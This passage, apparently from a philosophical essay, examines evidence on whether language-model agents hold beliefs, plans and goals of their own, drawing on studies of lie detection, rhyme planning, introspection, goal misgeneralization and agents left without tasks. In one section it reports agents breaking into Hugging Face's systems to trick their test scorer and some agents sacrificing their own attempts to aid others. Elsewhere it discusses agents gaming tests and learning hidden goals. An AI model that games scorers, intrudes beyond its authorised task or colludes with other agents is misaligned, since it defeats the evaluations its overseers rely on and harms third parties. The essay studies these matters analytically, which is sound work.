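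Changing the state is a more direct test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in a network's numbers that separated true statements from false ones, and they could make the model treat a false statement as true by pushing the numbers along it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If engineers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its advice as a belief would. In 2024 nobody had comprehensive tests like this. There was also some evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences, even when both are about cities.

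Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The study compared four detectors, including two probes and a program that judges the model's written reasoning. When prompts led 31 models to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on the model's internal activations or output probabilities did much worse. The judge of written reasoning still scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

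But an unreliable lie detector is not evidence that a machine has no beliefs, since polygraphs are also unreliable and the people they test do have beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

We can also ask whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, as they would be if they came from a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

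They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single number, z, standing for how strongly the model believed that, say, the player was the werewolf. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" depended on z in this way:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

For each kind of decision, β sets how sharply the answer switches as the belief z grows, and α and β together set the value of z at which it switches. For example, if β is 1 and α is 0.69, the model is as likely to say yes as no when z is one third. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

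The predictions were good for the most capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, the method still worked when the researchers fitted it to two areas and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

The experiment also tested whether models answered consistently when the same choice was reworded. Suppose a bet wins r points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if he isn't. If p is the probability that he is, the bet is worth taking when the expected gain, rp − (1 − p), is above zero, which means p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, that is one third. So "take this bet at two to one", "say yes if the probability is above a third" and "treat missing a werewolf as twice as bad as a false accusation"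 should all get the same answer. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to say yes to the equivalent instruction. The strongest models largely lacked these differences. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found a similar trend earlier, with larger models passing more checks on whether their answers to related questions agreed.

On Dennett's view, this is close to what it means to have a belief, at least about these matters. List would count it as evidence. But the giant lookup table could produce the same 16 answers, so anyone who thinks the table has no beliefs needs more than these answers to conclude that a model has them. A simple calculator of kidney risk would also pass the kidney part of the test, because it works out one number and could compare it with any threshold. The model's results are more impressive than the calculator's because the same model also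 plays Werewolf and predicts experiments, without separate programming for each. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

They also looked at how beliefs change as a model reasons. Two models each reasoned about the same case five separate times and gave several estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before, even though the facts of the case stayed the same. People can also reach different conclusions when they think over the same facts twice. But this result shows only that a model's own reasoning affects its estimates, and we would need other experiments to show that it weighs new evidence well. The result does support Beckmann and Butlin's idea that beliefs belong to the network as it runs in one conversation, since beliefs can differ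 between two conversations with the same network.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-studied candidate for an intention inside a language model is a plan to end a line of verse with a particular word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that patterns of activity connected with the rhyme appeared before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic, they had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

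TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended its line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed the pattern for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". So the model has one state for the aim of rhyming and another for a way of achieving it, and it can still pursue the aim after losing that way. Bratman's law student similarly changes subject but still intends to get the degree.

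*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that replacing the planned word with another changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the line break, several words before the rhyme. If the model had picked a rhyme only when it reached the end, a change at the line break should have made no difference.

But that stress test didn't find the same thing in the openly available models it examined. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of them. Hanna and Ameisen had more success in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They altered the rhyme that a model was heading for and checked whether the words before it changed too. The earlier words changed more than random variation in the output would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion adjustable numbers, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Only larger models may plan this way, or plans may be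 stored in different places in different models. Failing to find a plan in another model doesn't show that Claude had none, but it does mean we can't assume every language model has one.

Two other studies suggest how to make the tests stricter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information about a rhyme that is present in the network from information the network uses. It counts a state as active only if replacing it with one from a poem with a different rhyme redirects the ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) takes a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removes its last word and the line before it, and has the model fill in the missing word. If the model supplies "trick" unusually often, the rest of the line was probably leading up to that word.

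The findings about Claude are a serious problem for the claim that language models only reproduce patterns one word at a time. In this case, at least, they also meet List's requirement that a state make a difference to what a system does. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and nothing suggests that the model treats the question as settled, as you do once you have decided to visit your sister. The failing-test agent's plan lasts much longer, but mostly because the agent wrote it down. Nobody has yet shown in the same detail that a state inside a network guides a whole programming job.

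### Plans that someone can check

An agent might also write convincing plans without planning well. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in plain English, such as moving patients between hospital wards when every transfer leaves behind a dirty bed. Each task had exact rules, hidden from the models, that determined whether each step was possible and whether any plan would work. Ten tasks had no workable plan. The researchers ran 1,800 attempts, using nine ways of prompting or organising the models.

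When the model had to write out a complete plan beforehand, the best combination solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. The best result was only 40 per cent when the model worked as an agent, which took one step at a time and could check the current state at any time. The lower score is odd, because an agent could always have made the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Most failed attempts ended because the agent tried an impossible action.

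Models recognised only 32 of 360 impossible tasks as impossible. This bears on intention because you can't rationally intend to do what you believe to be impossible. The models may never have formed the belief that a task was impossible, or they may have formed it without it affecting what they did. The study can't show which happened, and only the second would count against their having working beliefs and intentions.

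The figures are also weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The researchers deliberately chose models without special training in long reasoning, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are now old. They also ended each attempt at the first impossible action, whereas the agent in the failing-test example gets an error message and can try again. Bad planning is also still planning, since a man who sets off for the airport without checking whether his flight has been cancelled is carrying out an intention. The study is a good reason not to infer skill at planning from plausible plans, but it doesn't settle whether the models had any plans.

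### Preferences and purposes

An agent with goals should make consistent choices. If you prefer a holiday in Spain to one in France, and France to Norway, you should prefer Spain to Norway. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and checked whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. They found that it explained larger models' choices better, and concluded that such models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

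In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that such preferences can depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. The models' answers changed with the format of the question, even when it changed in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone with a settled view. For instance, forcing a model to choose between two options can make it appear to have a preference when it would express none if allowed to be neutral. A model's choices may therefore fit one scale in one questionnaire and a different scale in another.

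Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models might do better, but the tests covered judgements of probability. A model could be consistent in those and still be inconsistent about what is desirable.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities toward an assigned goal. If a model can estimate the heights of blocks and can also stack them, we can work out how tall a tower it should manage when told to build the tallest one. A shorter tower suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested fell short, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately. This supports the idea that an assigned goal can guide many different steps, though imperfectly. It doesn't answer the objection that the goal belongs to someone else, or show whether machines pursue goals that nobody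 assigned.

### How much inconsistency an agent can have

People would fail many of these tests too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred to save 200 for certain when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but most preferred to gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths. We don't conclude that these people had no beliefs or goals, so inconsistency alone can't show that machines have none.

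*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026) gives a better way to decide how much inconsistency is too much. Its author, Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, accepts that substantial inconsistency is normal in people, but argues that agents have mechanisms that stop them from undermining themselves. At a party you may want to fill your plate at the buffet and to have your friends respect you. If you weighed these wants quite differently every few minutes, you would end up with neither, however cleverly you pursued each at the time. The danger grows as a creature gets better at pursuing goals, because it has more ways to undo its own work.

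On this view, we should ask whether anything corrects an agent's inconsistencies, as well as how often they occur. The failing-test agent would be undermining itself if it added a check for leap years, removed it two steps later to shorten the code, and then added it again. It doesn't do this in the episode. Each new error message brings it back to the same aim, and the plan in its running text keeps later edits consistent with earlier ones.

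People also rely on shopping lists, diaries and colleagues to act consistently, which weakens the objection that the agent's consistency comes from the test and the written plan rather than from the agent itself. Shea also allows that engineers can provide for unity of purpose through a system's design as well as its training. It would count against the agent if the network often ignored the written plan, because then nothing would keep its actions consistent.

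This also limits what unstable questionnaire answers can show. They are good evidence against the view that a language model carries one set of values into every conversation, but much weaker evidence about an agent's goals in the middle of a job. A woman may give a pollster different answers about foreign aid depending on the wording and still spend the afternoon purposefully mending a roof.

### Access to its own states

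Someone who reflects on her motives must have some way of knowing what they are. A language model can explain its edits by writing "I wanted the test to pass", but it may have learned such sentences from people and have no access to what produced the edits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as shouting, then added this pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it rarely claimed to notice anything when Lindsey had added nothing. The model couldn't have learned the right answer from its own text or from human writing, but it missed the concept too often to have dependable access to such states.

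Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the case of the forged plan. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the pattern for bread in the network's earlier activity, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intentional and to make up a reason for it. Its answers apparently depended on its earlier states and not only on the text. An agent like this might have some basis for objecting if someone secretly replaced its plan, though a skilled forger could remove that basis by altering the states as well.

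People also invent reasons for what they do, so the model's invented reason doesn't prove that it lacks insight into itself. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and then explained that it was better made. Something can also have intentions and know itself poorly, as a cat does on most views, since it has intentions but can't report them. So weak introspection doesn't count against the claim that the failing-test agent acts.

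It matters much more to Frankfurt and Korsgaard, though even perfect detection of planted concepts wouldn't satisfy them, because you can notice a craving without caring whether you act on it. They would want evidence of a state that restrains the agent's tendency to take shortcuts. Researchers could look for one by giving the agent an easy way to rig the test. If it declined, they could suppress the state that seemed to be restraining it, leave its knowledge of the code intact, and see whether it started to cheat.

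## Do machines pursue goals that nobody gave them?

People use the phrase "a goal of its own" to mean several things, and not all of them conflict with the view that machines are instruments of human purposes. If the failing-test agent did cheat, for example, people might say it had developed a goal of its own, because the programmer never wanted a rigged test.

People who say that a machine pursues a goal nobody gave it sometimes mean a step that the machine chose. Nobody told the failing-test agent to open the second file, but it did so only to make the test pass. If the programmer cancelled the job, it would have no reason to carry on. A satnav also chooses turnings that the driver never mentioned. Defenders of the instrument view can accept any number of steps like these.

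A goal that nobody gave a machine can also mean one that it picked up in training without anyone intending it to. Engineers might reward a model for writing code that passes tests and end up with one that aims to make the word "passed" appear on the screen. This case is harder to reconcile with the instrument view, because nobody designed the system for that purpose or uses it that way, so the goal isn't derived from anyone else's.

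The phrase can also refer to a standing disposition, such as a tendency to tidy up messy code whatever the task. If a company deliberately trained its assistant to be tidy, the aim came from the company, even though the user never asked for it. Such a disposition affects whether the machine is the company's instrument or the user's more than whether it is an instrument at all.

The most troubling case would be a machine that started a project when it had no task. Suppose the programmer left her agent running over a weekend with nothing to do and came back to find it halfway through writing a history of the calendar. She could hardly call the history her project, though she might still trace it to the agent's training or to something in its instructions.

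### The coin at the end of the level

The classic example of a goal mislearned in training comes from a simple video game. A character starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on levels that always had the coin at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

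They define a mislearned goal by comparing two explanations of what a system does:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is the route the system takes in the new setting. The left side is the probability of that route if the system were pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the system were only following a fixed rule, each averaged over many candidate rewards or rules. A system has mislearned its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the left side is larger on average.

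We can use similar reasoning to work out which goal the system is pursuing. Suppose the only candidates are the coin and the end of the level, and they seem equally likely at first. If the system is nine times as likely to run straight past the coin when its goal is the end of the level as when it is the coin, then after seeing it do so once we should be 90 per cent confident that its goal is the end of the level. In training, both goals led to the same routes, so we could not have told them apart however long we watched.

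The problem is easy to reduce in this game. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a system trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a system that went back for the coin after it had continued learning in the new levels without any reward. The standard system in that study got the coin 59 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a baseline system (55.5 per cent), because a system can easily run into a coin by accident.

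In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the system earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the system routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed its rewards. It had learned to treat collecting keys as an end in itself rather than as a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favours leaving descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

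The coin system jumps and dodges its way around obstacles to reach a place where nobody wanted it to go. A defender of the instrument view could say that it is just a faulty tool, like a rifle that shoots to the left, but a rifle doesn't find its way around obstacles.

A better reply is that the system may not have a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues use the word "goal" only for goal-directed behaviour. When they tested whether the system was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the results favoured moving right, which would be a minimal goal. It could also be a habit, like that of the system in the maze that kept turning left after the food there had become worthless. So the experiment shows that if trained systems have goals, those goals need not match any person's purpose.

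### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied how language-model agents behave without an assigned task by running six models from four companies three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the agent wrote a private note to itself, which became its input for the next one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly wrote only in reply, but it couldn't browse the web or run code.

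All 18 agents found something to do, and seven took up projects. One, built on OpenAI's o3 model, began by studying how ants follow scent trails to food. It came up with the idea of a "negative" scent that would mark routes to avoid, worked out the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. Because it could not run the program, it reasoned through the code instead and found four bugs.

Four agents experimented on themselves. One, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending the operator a message. Instead, it started by rereading its description of itself, then designed a less specific prediction for the following cycle. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One built on Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, then moved on to Gödel's theorems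 in logic. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent accepted that it had been looking for attractive links rather than rigorous ones.

All six runs with OpenAI's two models produced projects, all three with Opus produced philosophy, and xAI's Grok 4 did something different each time. Because the instructions were the same, this is the best evidence here that models have stable dispositions, but it doesn't show whether the companies wanted them. A company that trains a model to finish tasks may be pleased when it invents one, but a tendency towards philosophy could easily be a by-product of training.

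We should be careful about calling these projects the agents' own, because choosing a project was part of what the agents were asked to do. Their instructions gave them some freedom with the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. The o3 agent then set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", which closely repeats the wording of its instructions. The operator also told the Gemini agent that it had to generate its own goals.

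The consistency between runs is also less impressive than it looks. Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, so three runs from the same instructions would start out much alike. Low randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Grok had the lowest setting and varied the most, but three runs per model are very few for judging consistency.

Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of what the agents did, and does not claim that they were self-aware. None of them asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. They may have had no wish to continue, or ten cycles with a notebook may have given them little opportunity to show one.

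The OpenLife agents had far more opportunity to develop goals of their own, since they spent twelve weeks online without an assigned task. But the researchers had put them on a limited budget, so their interest in staying solvent isn't clearly such a goal either.

### Acting outside the task

In 2026, several companies' agents acted outside their authorised tasks. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated that August with Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined in to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

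If that is right, the agents chose to break in as a step towards passing the test they had been set, not as part of a larger project of their own. Nobody had authorised the break-in, and it was much worse than opening a second file, but it was the same kind of goal. This is consistent with the instrument view, as is a police dog knocking down a fence to get to a suitcase.

But training that rewards high scores might also produce a system that aims at high scores whatever its users ask for, and such a system would have behaved much the same way here. As with the coin, we would need a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour to tell which one a system has. We would also want evidence beyond the agents' written reasoning, since language models, like people, sometimes make up reasons for what they have done.

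According to Greenblatt, some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to get information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own test. These agents may have cared about the group's success, or they may have treated another agent's message as a new instruction.

METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could help distinguish a chosen step from a mislearned goal, which we can't do just by knowing that an agent broke the rules.

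### Who decides what to work on

The companies that build these systems say that people still decide what the work is for. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Its researchers used agents heavily, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

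That same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research its Claude models do. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would also identify the problem and decide what work to do about it. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research at level 4 in August and none of the work it measured at level 5.

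These statements are useful because level 5 comes close to what we are looking for, a system that finds its own problems to solve. But they come from companies that want to sell products and reassure regulators. The ratings also came from Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude studied how the company carried out its research tasks, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

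An outside review by METR in November 2026 reached a similar view of what the systems can do. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

None of this settles whether the systems have goals of their own. A junior researcher may spend years on problems her professor chose while caring a great deal about one he thinks is a waste of time. We couldn't learn about that interest just by knowing who set the laboratory's priorities. Still, the companies' statements are evidence against the idea that machines already run their own research, and they include no example of a machine choosing a problem because it cared about the answer.

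### Sixteen hours of whose time?

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, so a long time horizon doesn't show that a machine can stick to a purpose for that long. METR uses human time to put easy and hard problems on a single scale, assuming that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

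In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described METR's result for one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, as showing that it "could work for" at least 16 hours. The result means that the model could complete tasks that take people that long, though the model itself may need much less time. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do in a moment a multiplication that would take someone an hour with a pencil, without doing an hour of sustained work.

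Early in 2026, Anthropic found that the longest sessions of its programming agent lasted a little over 45 minutes before the agent stopped, nearly double the length of three months earlier, according to findings reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The increase didn't depend simply on the release of better models, so Anthropic suggested that models were capable of more autonomy than they used in practice.

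Running time doesn't measure how persistently a machine pursues a goal either, since a washing machine can run for three hours. A long, difficult task does require an agent to keep its later steps consistent with its earlier ones, so a long time horizon is some evidence that an agent can stick to a goal it has been given. But METR's testers choose the goal, and the attempt ends when the task does. To learn whether the agent had any lasting interest in the goal, we would have to see what it did when it was free to do something else.

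### What would count as its own

A machine's own goal should at least persist across settings. If the failing-test agent cared about the history of the calendar, its interest should survive a change of user, tools or wording. Models give unstable answers to questionnaires about their preferences, which is a reason to doubt that they have such goals. Szeider's agents often kept to a theme for several cycles, but each could see its earlier notes and had no other task.

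In pursuing the goal, the agent should also give up something else that matters to its choices. The coin system gives up nothing when it runs past a coin, because it never learned to seek coins. The system that hoarded keys did delay its rewards, and the OpenAI agents that ended their own attempts gave up their chance of passing. Szeider's agents had no competing demands, so they gave up nothing for their projects.

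But a person can also have a compulsion for years and give up a great deal for it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving like that and would be glad to lose it, but the craving does not respond to his reasons for giving it up. A mathematician who has spent ten years trying to prove a theorem will stop if someone shows her that it is false. The key-collecting system would probably go on collecting useless keys until engineers retrained it.

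In the Hugging Face incident, one agent may have rejected a goal for a reason. A passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that declined to take part after concluding that what another agent was doing was malicious. This might instead be a trained refusal that the word "malicious" sets off. We could learn more by telling such an agent that the owners had given permission and checking whether its answer changed.

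A cat can act without being able to revise its goals for reasons, so action doesn't require that ability. But some defenders of the instrument view say that only people can disown the goals they were given, and a machine that could revise its goals for reasons would be a counterexample.

Researchers could test for all of this by giving an agent free time and no hint that they wanted it to explore. If it started writing a history of the calendar, they could assign it other work and see whether it later returned to the history, even when that took time from something else it tended to pursue. They could then show it a better history that someone had already written and, separately, an irrelevant message about the weather. If it gave up the project because of the better history but not because of the message, it would be treating the project much as a person treats her own.
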